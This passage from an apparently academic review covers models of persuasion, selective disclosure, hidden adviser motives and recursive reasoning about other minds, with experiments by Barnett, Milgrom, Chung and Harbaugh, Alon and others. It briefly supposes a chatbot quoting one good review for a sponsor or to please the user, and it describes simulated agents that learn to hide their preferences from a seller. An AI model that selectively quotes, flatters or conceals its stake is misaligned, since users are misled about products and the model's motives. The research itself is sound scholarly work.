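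Barnett and colleagues compare the models by the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), in which lower scores are again better.

| Model | WAIC (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Neutral reference point | 57.7 ± 9.9 |
| Minimum acceptable strength | −13.3 ± 9.6 |
| Vigilant listener, the same for everyone | −13.3 ± 9.5 |
| Mix of vigilant and literal listeners, set by the participant's answer as contestant | −16.4 ± 9.1 |

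The best model leads by about 3 points, with standard errors of about 9 on each score. Because every model was fitted to the same answers, the gap is somewhat less uncertain than those errors suggest, but it is still small. When the vigilant-listener model does not use what participants said as contestants, it only ties with the minimum-standard rule, so its advantage comes from information about which participants expected the strongest stick. None of the rival models had that information, and a version of the rule that gave the two groups different standards might have done as well. The researchers say that such a rule could draw on similar ideas about where the evidence comes from.

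The best-fitting version has β = 2.26, but it also lowers every predicted rating by about 11 points to allow for how people use the slider. Reasoning about the speaker therefore accounts for only part of the drop from 50 to 34.7. The 15-point difference between the two groups is stronger evidence, because the correction is the same for both.

Even that difference is a correlation. The researchers did not assign anyone to expect strong or weak evidence, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game. The researchers checked for this and found little sign of it. On a strict test of whether a participant's answers were consistent, 89% of those who expected the strongest stick passed, compared with 86% of the rest, and the main result held among those who passed. But everyone played the contestant before judging, which may have prompted them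 to think about a contestant's motives. An experiment that first showed people contestants with different habits could test the cause more directly, though the researchers warn that it would be hard to tell exactly what this training had changed.

### Many selected facts

A speaker who can choose what to report more than once can mislead a listener further. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of a researcher, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. They compare a credulous model listener, which assumes that the speaker only wants to inform, with a vigilant one, which allows for possible bias. The credulous listener learns quickly from a cooperative speaker but is easily misled by a persuasive one. The vigilant listener takes longer but gets closer to the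 truth, even when the speaker only wants to persuade, because it considers what else the speaker could have said.

Suppose the laptop is bad, and each week the seller receives three new reports and shows only the best. A shopper who takes each report at face value will typically multiply her odds that the laptop is good by about 1.4 a week. Her odds move further from the truth as the reports accumulate, reaching around 27 to 1 after ten weeks. A shopper who allows for the selection roughly halves her odds each week and soon concludes that the laptop is bad.

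Suspicion can mislead her just as badly. Suppose the laptop is good and an honest seller shows her a random report each week. If she is certain that he always picks the best report, she also roughly halves her odds that the laptop is good each week, and ends up convinced that it is bad. Allowing for both kinds of seller is safer, but then she has to work out which kind she is dealing with while she learns about the laptop. This may be why vigilant listeners learn more slowly. Fang and colleagues studied simulated listeners, so their results do not show which kind of listener people resemble.

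### Too many reasons

So far the listener has learned from evidence that was weaker than she expected. She may also learn something from a speaker who offers more than the occasion calls for. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues, in *The lady doth protest too much!*, model a speaker who decides whether it is worth the effort to give reasons for something he has done. His utility is

U(u) = log P(the action was good enough | u) − C(u)

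where the probability is the listener's and C(u) is the effort. Suppose the reasons have a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and giving them costs 0.5. If the listener already thinks it 90% likely that the action was good enough, the reasons raise that to 97%, which is worth only 0.07 to the speaker, so he will probably not bother. If she starts at 30%, they raise it to 60%, which is worth 0.69. A listener who hears four reasons for ordering a takeaway can therefore infer that the speaker expected her to disapprove, and may begin to wonder whether there is something to disapprove of.

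In the experiment, 60 people read text messages between two characters. The sender mentioned either an everyday action or a bigger decision, such as moving to a new flat, and gave either no reasons or four good ones. Participants rated how favourably the sender had expected the recipient to view the action, and how favourably the recipient would view it now.

For everyday actions, giving reasons lowered the first rating, as the model predicts. It neither lowered nor raised the second, so the experiment did not show that giving reasons makes an argument less persuasive than giving none. For bigger decisions, reasons raised the second rating. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that the reasons for everyday actions helped and aroused suspicion in roughly equal measure. That would fit the results, but readers may instead not have cared why someone had ordered a takeaway.

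In the conversations about bigger decisions, the recipient had hinted that she wanted an explanation, while in the everyday ones the reasons came unprompted. Participants may have been responding to that difference rather than to the size of the decision. The researchers also tested only zero reasons and four, and they note that the most persuasive number may lie in between.

### Saying nothing

A speaker who cannot lie can still choose to show nothing. Suppose laptops come in grades 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller has a certificate that proves his laptop's grade. He can show it or keep quiet, and buyers pay according to the grade they expect.

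If buyers assumed that a silent seller had an average laptop, grade 3, sellers with grades 4 and 5 would show their certificates to get a better price. Silence would then mean grade 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with grade 3 would gain by showing theirs. That would leave grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with grade 2 would show theirs too. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only sellers with grade 1 have no reason to show a certificate, and buyers take silence to mean grade 1.

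Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version of this result. A salesman earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold, and he has several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of them, report it exactly, or describe it vaguely, for instance by saying that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, but what he says must be true. Milgrom shows that if the buyer always acts on her own best reading of the report, the salesman reveals everything that matters to her decision.

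The proof starts from the fact that the salesman could always show all his data. Any other report he chooses must therefore leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands his strategy cannot be too optimistic on average, so her estimates must have the same average as under full disclosure. Since none of them is lower than it would be under full disclosure, none can be higher either. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made essentially the same argument, as Milgrom acknowledges.

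Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman discloses the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one disclosed. The seller who always shows the best of three reports follows the same strategy for a buyer who can take in only one.

### When silence does not mean the worst

The argument holds only if every seller has a certificate to show. Suppose half the sellers have none, whatever the grade of their laptop, and buyers cannot tell which sellers these are. Sellers with certificates for grades 3, 4 and 5 still show them, but those with certificates for grades 1 and 2 now stay silent. The average grade of a silent seller's laptop is then 2.57, so a seller with grade 2 does better by not showing the certificate, and the unravelling stops.

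Faint praise works in a similar way. Barnett and colleagues cite research on remarks such as "James has very good handwriting", which suggest that there is nothing better to say about James. The remark suggests this only if the speaker knows James well enough to have said something better.

Buyers must also know what the seller could have shown. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can check a claim like "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme assumption. He suggests a model in which the buyer cannot verify how many facts the seller has, but does not develop it. A user faces this problem when a chatbot reads thousands of reviews and quotes one good one, whether it chose that review for a sponsor or to please her. She can suspect that it left out worse reviews, but she cannot tell from the quotation how many reviews there were or whether most were favorable.

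Finally, the listener has to know which way the speaker wants to shift her beliefs. Suppose again that every speaker has a certificate, but the speaker is equally likely to be a seller, who wants the shopper to think well of the laptop, or a rival, who wants the opposite. If the shopper assumes that silence means an average laptop, sellers keep quiet about grades 1 and 2, and rivals keep quiet about grades 4 and 5. The undisclosed grades then average exactly 3, so her assumption is correct and nobody has a reason to behave differently.

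The same uncertainty restores the value of weak support. In the example with three reports, a weak report from a seller who always showed his best lowered the shopper's probability to 0.28. A weak report from a rival who always showed the worst would raise it to 0.87, because it would mean that none of the three was contrary. If she thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the seller or the rival, a weak report leaves her at 0.59, almost the same as if someone had picked it at random.

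## When the speaker's interests are hidden

A shopper learns little from a weak report if she cannot tell whether the speaker is a seller or a rival. She is often in that position, since she may not know whether a chatbot earns a commission on the laptop it recommends, or whether a colleague who praises a fund gets a referral fee. She then has to judge from a single message both whether the product is good and whether the adviser has a stake.

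### Two unknowns and one message

Write m for the adviser's motive. The listener now updates her beliefs about the state and the motive together:

L₁(s, m | u) ∝ P(s) · P(m) · S₁(u | s, m)

This rule adds the speaker's motive to the earlier rule as another unknown, and it assumes that the motive and the state are unrelated before the speaker says anything. In Barnett and colleagues' version, the unknown motive is the persuasion weight β. The listener finds the probability that the product is good by summing over all the adviser's possible motives, and the probability that he is honest by summing over all the states.

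Suppose a shopper's adviser is either honest or interested. An honest adviser says "buy" if the product is good and "don't buy" if it is bad. An interested one always says "buy". The shopper thinks the two types are equally likely, and that the product is equally likely to be good or bad, so she starts with four equally likely combinations.

| Adviser | Product | What he says | Probability before | Probability after "buy" |
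|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Good | "Buy" | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Honest | Bad | "Don't buy" | 1/4 | 0 |
| Interested | Good | "Buy" | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Interested | Bad | "Buy" | 1/4 | 1/3 |

When the adviser says "buy", her belief that the product is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and her belief that he is honest falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If he says "don't buy", only the second row remains possible, so she knows that the product is bad and that he is honest.

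Interested advisers say "buy" twice as often as honest ones, so a listener who hears "buy" is right to trust the adviser somewhat less. An honest adviser therefore loses some of the listener's trust when he truthfully recommends a good product.

After he says "buy", explaining away links her beliefs about the product and his honesty, as it did with the commission on laptop A. If she learns that he is interested, her belief that the product is good drops back from 2/3 to 1/2, and if she learns that he is honest, it rises to 1. Learning about the product also changes her belief about him. If she tries it and likes it, her belief that he is honest recovers from 1/3 to 1/2, and if it turns out to be bad, she knows he is interested.

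### How disagreement about products becomes distrust of people

The example gave the product even odds. Suppose instead that two shoppers have the same open mind about the adviser but disagree about the product. An optimist thinks it 90% likely to be good and a sceptic 10%. If g is a shopper's prior that the product is good, then with even odds on the adviser

P(honest | "buy") = g / (1 + g)

which is 0.47 for the optimist and 0.09 for the sceptic. The sceptic thinks the product is probably bad, and only an interested adviser would recommend a bad product.

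A critic now says "don't buy". Either he is honest, or he works for a rival and says "don't buy" about everything. Both shoppers think these two possibilities are equally likely.

| Shopper | Belief that the product is good, before any advice | Belief that the adviser who says "buy" is honest | Belief that the critic who says "don't buy" is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
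| Sceptic | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The shoppers began with identical opinions of both advisers and reasoned correctly from the same words, yet each now distrusts the adviser who disagreed with her. The distrust carries over to other subjects. If the first adviser then says "buy" about a second product, which both shoppers gave a 0.5 chance of being good, the optimist's estimate rises to 0.66 and the sceptic's only to 0.52.

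Oktar and colleagues suggested that polarisation may grow because partisans assume that sources on the other side are selfish. The calculation shows one way people could reach that assumption without being prejudiced against the sources. It doesn't show that political distrust arises this way. A single "buy" also doesn't push the shoppers apart on the first product, because it doubles the odds for both of them.

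### Repeated advice when nobody sees the outcome

Advice about other products can help the shopper work out the adviser's type, even if she never learns how any of those products turned out. She learns nothing if he recommends the same product again, because either type would repeat himself.

Suppose half of all products are good. An honest adviser says "buy" about five products in a row only one time in 32, whereas one with a stake in the outcome always does. After five recommendations, the listener thinks there is only a 3% chance that the adviser is honest and a 52% chance that each product, including the first, is good. If he had said "don't buy" about the fifth, she would have been certain that he was honest and that the other four were good.

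A shopper can judge an adviser's honesty from his recommendations only if she knows how often an honest adviser would say "buy". If nine products in ten are good, five recommendations leave a 37% chance that he is honest. If one in ten is good, the chance is about one in 100,000. Two shoppers who disagree about how common good products are can therefore hear the same five recommendations and disagree sharply about his honesty.

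It also works only if the interested adviser doesn't try to hide his interest. If he says "don't buy" about half the products, whatever their quality, the shopper can't distinguish him from an honest adviser, however many messages he sends. He can even choose the half on which he earns least. To catch him, the shopper has to see how the products turn out, and in this example one bad product that he recommended is enough.

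A real adviser may also learn as he goes. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) reports an experiment on this with students at Waseda University. A hidden pot is either blue or red, and three of its five balls have the pot's colour. In each round the adviser draws three balls, putting each one back, and says "blue" or "red". The guesser then guesses the colour of the pot, which stays the same for all ten rounds (twenty in some conditions). Nobody learns the answer until the end. An unbiased adviser earns money when the guess is right, while a biased one earns money whenever the guess is one particular colour, right or wrong.

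A change of advice suggests that the adviser is unbiased, since a biased one has no reason to change. But it also suggests that he doesn't know much. When an unbiased adviser switches colours, he has seen at most three more balls of the new colour than of the old, so he can be no more than 77% sure of his new advice. Advice that never changes may mean that he has strong evidence or that he is biased.

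In theory, a guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, because even a small chance that the adviser is unbiased makes his hint better than a coin toss. When bias was possible, participants followed human advisers only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow advice that had just changed, and less likely the longer it had stayed the same. When they knew the adviser was unbiased, changes still made them less likely to follow the advice, but repetition did not. This supports the researchers' view that people take repetition as a sign of bias and revision as a sign of ignorance. Guessers whose advisers had changed their advice more often were also more inclined to believe, at the end, that the advisers were unbiased.

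In the first ten rounds, unbiased human advisers changed their advice 3.66 times, compared with 2.61 for a computer program that followed the evidence. Kamijo and colleagues think the advisers were more likely to have paid too much attention to the latest draw than to have been trying to look impartial. In 89.5% of cases, they named the colour drawn most often in that round.

In some conditions the program replaced the human adviser, and participants followed it more often than they followed people. The researchers see this as a possible way to restore trust in expert advice. However, they had told participants exactly how the program worked, including that it might be biased and that it made mistakes 10% of the time. Most people know less than that about a chatbot. The difference was also clearest for biased advisers, whose advice least deserved trust. Compliance with biased advice was about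 15 percentage points higher when it came from the program.

### Credulity, cynicism and misread motives

A credulous listener assumes that no adviser has a stake in what she chooses. In the two-type example, hearing "buy" makes her certain that the product is good, although a third of the products she buys on such advice will be bad. Experience may not correct her, because she gives interested advisers zero probability, and updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. When a product disappoints her, she can only suppose that an honest adviser made a mistake, so she doubts his competence even when the real problem was his motive.

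The cynic assumes that every adviser is interested. She therefore gives "buy" a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of the correct 2, and ignores useful advice. She also cannot interpret "don't buy", the only message in this example that she could rely on completely.

In Kamijo and colleagues' study, guessers rejected about a quarter of the only advice they had. Suspicion of the adviser's motives probably explains no more than a third of these rejections, since ruling out bias raised compliance by only about 8 percentage points. The rest may be due to doubts about the adviser's knowledge, or to error.

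A listener can also allow for the speaker having a stake but be wrong about what it is. Suppose the shopper has considered only that the adviser may earn a commission on the product, when he works for a rival and says "don't buy" about everything. She will take his words as proof of honesty, which they would be only if nobody had an interest in saying "don't buy".

Honest mistakes cause a similar problem. If an honest adviser wrongly recommends a bad product 10% of the time, a bad recommendation no longer proves that he has a stake in the outcome, though it still lowers the probability that he is honest from 50% to 9%. Kamijo and colleagues' participants seem to have had trouble telling honest mistakes from bias. They followed correct hints more often than wrong ones in every condition, but the gap was narrower when bias was possible. Guessers who could draw one ball of their own each round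 followed fewer of the wrong hints, so even a little independent evidence helped.

### Building a reputation and spending it

The advisers discussed so far have not cared what the listener thinks of them. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. In the model, advisers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even an untrustworthy adviser has a reason to be reliable for a while. Sobel also describes when such an adviser benefits from using that reputation to mislead the listener.

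Suppose an adviser who earns a commission on each sale advises a shopper on two products in turn, and she finds out how good the first one is before she hears about the second. She buys a product if she thinks it is at least 65% likely to be good. The first product is bad. If he says "buy", he earns the first commission, but she realizes he has a stake in the sale and ignores his advice on the second product. If he says "don't buy", he gives up the first commission but keeps her trust. When he then says "buy" for the second product, her belief that it is good rises to 67%, so she buys it and he earns the second commission.

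Suppose a shopper asks an adviser about two products in turn, without knowing that he earns a commission on each. If the second commission is larger, he will tell the truth about the first product and then recommend the second regardless of its quality. The shopper gets accurate advice about the first product but learns nothing from it about his motive, because an honest adviser would have said the same. Accurate advice on a small sale is poor evidence of honesty if the adviser knew that a larger sale was coming.

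### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

An honest adviser who wants the listener to trust him later may give worse advice as a result. In the economist Stephen Morris's 2001 theory of political correctness, an unbiased expert avoids the recommendation that a biased expert would make, to keep a reputation for being unbiased.

Suppose the same shopper cannot test the first product in time. The product is good and the adviser is honest. If he says "buy", her belief in his honesty falls to 1/3. When he later says "buy" about the second product, she is only 60% sure that it is good and doesn't buy it. If he says "don't buy" about the first product, she becomes certain that he is honest and follows his advice on the second. If the second product matters much more to her than the first, he serves her better by advising her not to buy the first, even though it is good.

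But this can't last once the customer understands it. If honest advisers say "don't buy" about good products as well as bad ones, she learns about the adviser's motive from those words, but nothing about the product. Advisers with a stake in the sale then have a reason to say them too.

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a similar effect in a game with no later rounds for the adviser to consider. The adviser knows which of two projects, A or B, is better for his client. The better project is worth $10 to her and the other is worth nothing. She can instead choose an alternative of her own, worth anything from nothing to $10, in which case the adviser earns nothing. An unbiased adviser earns $8 whichever project she chooses. A biased one earns $10 if she chooses A and $5 if she chooses B. Even the unbiased adviser wants her to choose one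 of the projects, so he is less selfless than the honest adviser in the earlier examples.

Suppose the client thinks the two types of adviser are equally likely, biased advisers always recommend A, and unbiased ones tell the truth. After "A", the client gives A a 2/3 probability of being better, and after "B" she is certain that B is better. She is more likely to accept "B", so an unbiased adviser does better to recommend B even if A is better. If unbiased advisers do this half the time, the probability that "B" is true falls to 2/3. But the probability that "A" is true also falls, to 3/5, because fewer of the people who recommend A are unbiased. The client is still more likely to accept "B", so the process continues until neither recommendation tells her which project is better. In the model, only a reluctance to lie can prevent this.

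The researchers ran four sessions, each with twenty business students at Indiana University. The table shows how often advisers recommended the worse project in the last five of ten rounds.

| What the client knew | Adviser | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser was unbiased | Unbiased | 11% | 10% |
| The adviser was biased | Biased | 41% | 13% |
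| The adviser could be either | Biased | 56% | 19% |
| The adviser could be either | Unbiased | 13% | 51% |

When clients could not tell biased advisers from unbiased ones, the unbiased advisers falsely recommended B about five times as often as when clients knew they were unbiased. They learned the advantage of doing this over the rounds. Because participants influenced one another within a session, Chung and Harbaugh treat each session as a single observation, which leaves only four, but the change appeared in all of them. All participants also went through the conditions in the same order, so biased advisers may have continued a habit from the previous condition. Habit does not explain the unbiased advisers' behavior, because nothing earlier in the experiment had rewarded them for falsely recommending B.

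When the adviser could be either biased or unbiased, false recommendations of A and B were about equally common, so clients should have accepted each about 66% of the time. They accepted 52% of recommendations for A and 72% for B. They were suspicious of A, which a biased adviser would recommend, but not of B, which an unbiased adviser would falsely recommend to avoid looking biased. The difference for B is small, and the researchers say they would need more data to be sure of it.

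Clients who knew that the adviser was biased were too suspicious. They accepted "A" 45% of the time, when accepting it 68% of the time would have earned them the most. This may be partly due to a dislike of risk, since clients accepted too few recommendations in most conditions. Over the whole experiment, clients earned about $27 each, compared with about $30 if they had responded to the advice in the best way and $20 if they had always ignored it, so advice was useful even when it came from people with a stake.

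In a final condition, advisers gave biased advice even though they earned the same from both projects. Both players knew that a good project B would be worth only $5 to the client, so the client already leaned towards A. Advisers recommended A in 62% of the cases in which B was better, because it was easier to persuade the client to choose A.

### Well-meaning advisers who don't adapt

Advisers do not always take a listener's suspicion into account, even when doing so would help her. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, studied a game with three options in a row, one of which is right. The listener earns $16 for the right option, $13 for one next to it and $10 for one two steps away. She starts with option 1 and believes the three options have 45%, 35% and 20% chances of being right. One time in three, her advice comes from a person who knows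 the answer and shares her interests. Otherwise it comes from a computer that always recommends option 3.

If the human adviser always tells the truth, a listener who hears "3" should give the options probabilities of 41%, 32% and 27%. She earns $13.41 on average if she stays with option 1 and $12.59 if she switches to option 3, so she should ignore the advice. An adviser who knows that option 3 is right should therefore recommend option 2, which she will accept, earning $13 instead of $10. She would earn $16 by choosing option 3, but she won't believe an adviser who recommends it.

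About 70% of listeners behaved as the theory predicts, accepting "2" and rejecting "3". In the first round, only 21% of advisers made the best recommendations, while 63% simply told the truth. Advisers learned after every round how their listener would have responded to each recommendation, but after twenty rounds the share making the best recommendations had risen only to 45%. In an extra round, advisers could choose a separate set of recommendations for each way the listener might respond, and 78% chose correctly for a listener who would reject "3".

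Ballyk concludes that the advisers knew how to respond to a wary listener and had no strong objection to saying something untrue, but did not think about her wariness when choosing what to say. The extra round may have given them a hint by showing the possible responses side by side. A second version of the experiment, which is less open to this criticism, asked advisers before some rounds to predict what most listeners would do. The share who made the best recommendations was 36% to 84% higher, in relative terms, than in the same rounds of the first version.

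In both Ballyk's experiment and Chung and Harbaugh's, roughly half of the advisers who could gain from distorting the truth were doing so by the end. A listener who assumes either that honest people always speak plainly or that they always choose their words to avoid suspicion will therefore be wrong about many of them.

### Holding back the strongest argument

Persuaders may also avoid their strongest evidence because using it would suggest that they are trying to persuade. In *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018) examine how people choose and interpret evidence when they also consider the communicator's bias. They report that stronger evidence did not always lead to stronger conclusions, because it made people suspect that the communicator had selected it.

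In the earlier example of a seller with three test reports, suppose the shopper thinks the seller is equally likely to be someone who shows a random report or someone who always shows the best one. A strong report raises her belief that the laptop is good from 50% to 67%, and her belief that he is selecting from 50% to 66%. A weak report lowers her belief that the laptop is good to 46%, and her belief that he is selecting to 45%. He can therefore look more neutral by showing a weak report, but this also makes the laptop look worse.

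Barnett and colleagues model a speaker who expects the listener to reason in this way. In outline, his utility is

U(u) = log L₁(s* | u) − w · C(u)

where s* is again the conclusion he wants her to reach, C(u) is how biased she will think he is after hearing u, and w is how much that matters to him. If C(u) is the probability that he is selecting, the seller who has both kinds of report prefers the weak one when w is above about 1.8. If he doesn't care how he looks, w is zero and he shows the strong one. He also shows the strong one if she already knows his motive, because no choice of report will then change her opinion of him.

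There is little direct evidence for this model so far. When Barnett and colleagues added this more careful speaker to their analysis of the Stick Contest, the score of their best model improved from −16.4 to −18.3, with a standard error of about 9 on each, and a second measure of fit did not improve. The participants who said that a contestant would hold back his best stick may have reasoned this way. But the judge knew what each contestant wanted, so the contestants had no hidden motives, and Barnett and colleagues only conjecture a connection to Perfors and colleagues' finding.

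## How many levels of mutual modelling the agents use

Barnett and colleagues' more careful speaker reasons one step further than the adviser on commission, because he expects the listener to think about his motives. A listener who knows this can reason one step further still. The formulas set no limit on the number of steps, so anyone who uses them has to choose how many each party takes.

In level-k models, each agent has a fixed level of reasoning and expects an opponent exactly one level lower. In cognitive-hierarchy models, the agent expects a mixture of opponents from all the lower levels. Both kinds of model start from an agent who does not reason about the other side at all, such as the literal listener.

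### The exaggeration ladder

Suppose the shopper asks an adviser how much to spend on a laptop. The state s is the best amount for her, 700 euros, and he wants her to spend b = 100 euros more than that. A more expensive laptop earns him a larger commission, but she will return it if she overspends by too much.

A literal listener spends whatever the adviser says, so a level-1 speaker says 800. A level-1 listener knows this and subtracts 100. A level-2 speaker expects her to subtract 100 and says 900, a level-2 listener subtracts 200, and so on. If the speaker is at level k and the listener at level j, then

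u = s + k · b

a = u − j · b = s + (k − j) · b

These levels match the subscripts in S₁ and L₁. The table shows how much the listener spends when 700 is best for her.

| Speaker | What he says | Level-0 listener spends | Level-1 listener spends | Level-2 listener spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (truthful) | 700 | 700 | 600 | 500 |
| Level 1 | 800 | 800 | 700 | 600 |
| Level 2 | 900 | 900 | 800 | 700 |

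When she and the adviser are at the same level, she spends the right amount, even though his advice is false from level 1 upwards. If she is one level behind, she spends 100 too much, which is what he wants. If she is one level ahead, she spends 100 too little, which leaves him 200 short of his target, so both of them lose.

Whenever the listener adjusts for the adviser's exaggeration, the adviser has a reason to exaggerate more, so the levels of modelling have no natural end. Instead of choosing a level, economists look for an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

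A cognitive-hierarchy speaker exaggerates less than a level-k speaker. Suppose he thinks half of listeners are literal and half subtract 100, and his loss grows with the square of the distance from his target. He then adds 150, whereas the level-2 speaker in the table adds 200.

### When reports have an upper limit

The listener can undo any of these exaggerations exactly if she knows the speaker's level and he has room to exaggerate. Suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 euros, and the speaker cannot name a figure above 1,000. A level-1 speaker then says "1,000" whenever the right amount is 900 or more. A level-1 listener who hears this does best to spend 950, which may be wrong by up to 50 even though her level matches his.

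The problem grows with depth. A level-2 speaker, who adds 200, reaches the top of the scale when the right amount is 800, and a level-3 speaker reaches it at 700. With each level, more states share the few messages at or near the top. Lower down, the listener can still recover the truth by subtraction. Letters of reference may have a similar problem, since a referee who calls every decent candidate "outstanding" has no stronger word left for the best one.

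### Beliefs about the other agent's beliefs

The ladder represents each agent only as a number added or subtracted. Interactive POMDPs are a more general framework for agents who act repeatedly and learn about each other. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that cannot see the state directly. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them after each observation, and chooses actions for their long-run reward.

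The interactive version adds the other agent to what the first one is uncertain about. Write θ for the other agent's type, which consists of its goals and its beliefs. A listener who receives message u updates by

P(s, θ | u) ∝ P(s, θ) · P(u | s, θ)

This resembles the earlier rule for a hidden motive, but θ also contains the speaker's beliefs about the listener, which may include what he thinks she believes about him. The speaker can therefore plan several messages ahead by predicting how each will change her beliefs. According to *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), RSA models are a special case of this framework.

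The computation this generality requires grows quickly with depth. If the other agent could be any of M types, an agent at level k has to solve M^k decision problems, each of which may be hard. With ten types, that means ten problems at level 1 and a thousand at level 3. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* that exact solutions cannot practically be computed at the higher levels.

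### A buyer who hides what it likes

The same paper simulates a small market in which the buyer is the speaker and the seller is the listener. The buyer first takes either an apple or an orange, and this choice is its message. The distance it walks to get the fruit is subtracted from its payoff. The seller sees the choice and the distances but not how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer can buy one more. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

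Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1, with buyers at levels −1, 1 and 3 and sellers at levels 0 and 2. Each agent models the one just below it.

The level −1 buyer ignores the seller and usually takes the fruit that is worth more to it after subtracting the length of the walk. The level-0 seller can therefore learn a lot from the choice. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the apple is probably worth at least 8 to it, so the seller charges just under 8.

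The level-1 buyer begins to disguise its preferences. Suppose the apple is one step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is nine steps away and worth 9.5. (This example leaves out the randomness in the simulated choices.) If the buyer takes the orange, it gains 0.5, but the seller then charges almost 9 for the next orange, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. If it takes the apple, it loses 0.5 but reveals almost nothing about its preferences. The seller then prices both fruits at about 5, so the buyer gains 4.5 on the orange, for a total of 4.

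In the simulations, the level-1 buyer always took an apple that was one step away, however little it liked apples. It also hid how much it liked more distant ones. A naive buyer started to prefer an apple seven steps away once the apple was worth 7, but the level-1 buyer waited until it was worth about 7.5. The level-0 seller then underestimated how much the buyer liked apples and charged less for them.

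The level-2 seller stops believing these signals. When the buyer takes a fruit that is very close, the seller learns nothing and prices both fruits equally. When the buyer takes the more distant fruit, the seller treats this as strong evidence that the buyer prefers it, because a level-1 buyer would reveal its preference only for a fruit it liked very much. Advice against the adviser's own interest is convincing for a similar reason. But disbelieving the signals does not tell the seller what the buyer has hidden. In the example with the orange, this seller would also charge about 5.

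The level-3 buyer can disguise its preferences slightly when the fruits are about equally far away, but otherwise it behaves much like the level-1 buyer. Alon and colleagues measure how much a buyer's choice reveals about its preferences using mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the choice reduces uncertainty about them. Mutual information falls considerably between levels −1 and 1 but little, if at all, between levels 1 and 3.

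The researchers take this as a hint that the benefits of deeper modelling level off, at least in tasks like this one. In the exaggeration ladder, by contrast, a speaker always gained by moving one level above the listener. The difference probably comes partly from the messages, because an adviser who names a price can exaggerate by a larger amount, which a buyer with only two choices cannot do.

The buyer deceives the seller because it wants a low price and can predict how the seller will set it. Its goals include no separate reward for deception, whereas earlier work on similar agents added a reward for hiding their intentions. The simulations do not show whether real customers behave like this, and Alon and colleagues leave that question to later research.

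### Suspicion that goes too deep

An agent with a fixed level can also do badly when the other side is simpler than it expects. On the ladder, a level-1 listener who meets a truthful adviser spends 600 when she should spend 700. *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates agents who lose trust and reward in this way, and a longer paper, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), develops the result.

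The longer paper gives the example of a friend who does not wave back in the street. The simplest explanation is that he did not see you. A deeper one is that he saw you and chose to ignore you, and a still deeper one is that he followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you.

The simulated agents play an ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The simplest senders either make random offers or bargain, starting near zero and raising the offer after each rejection, up to a limit. A level-0 receiver works out which kind of sender it is facing. It rejects the bargainer's low offers until they improve, but accepts any tolerable offer from the random sender, because rejection would not change the next one.

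A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which the bargainer would be very unlikely to make, and then offers the minimum. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so the level-0 receiver never detects the deception. A level-2 receiver does detect it, and pretends to be harder to satisfy than it is, which can lead the sender to offer more.

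Against simple senders, though, the level-2 receiver does worse than the level-0 one. It needs five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the level-0 receiver, because it suspects a trick. It also mistakes the bargainer for a random sender, because persistent offers near zero do not fit the trick it expects from a level-1 sender. It then accepts most of the bargainer's offers, and it rejects so rarely that it never learns that the bargainer would have offered more after a rejection.

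Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism for paranoia. The receiver's slowness to recognise a random sender fits paranoia fairly well. The mistake that loses the receiver more fits less well, because the receiver gives in to a sender it could have pushed for more. The researchers also ran a version in which all the agents chose more randomly. In that version, the level-2 receiver mistook random offers for those of a harmless but erratic level-1 sender, so the false belief in a trick arose only when the receiver could read the offers as deliberate.

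These failures follow from the assumption that the opponent is exactly one level below. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024), a position paper about language models, divides reasoning about other minds into two steps. The agent must first decide whether such reasoning is needed and how deep it should go, and then draw its conclusions. In these recursive models, a listener who subtracts perfectly still gets the wrong answer if she is wrong about the speaker's level.

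### Noticing a deeper opponent

An agent cannot correctly model an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does, because its models cover only the levels below its own. A model of a deeper opponent would have to contain a complete model of the agent itself, which leads to paradoxes of self-reference.

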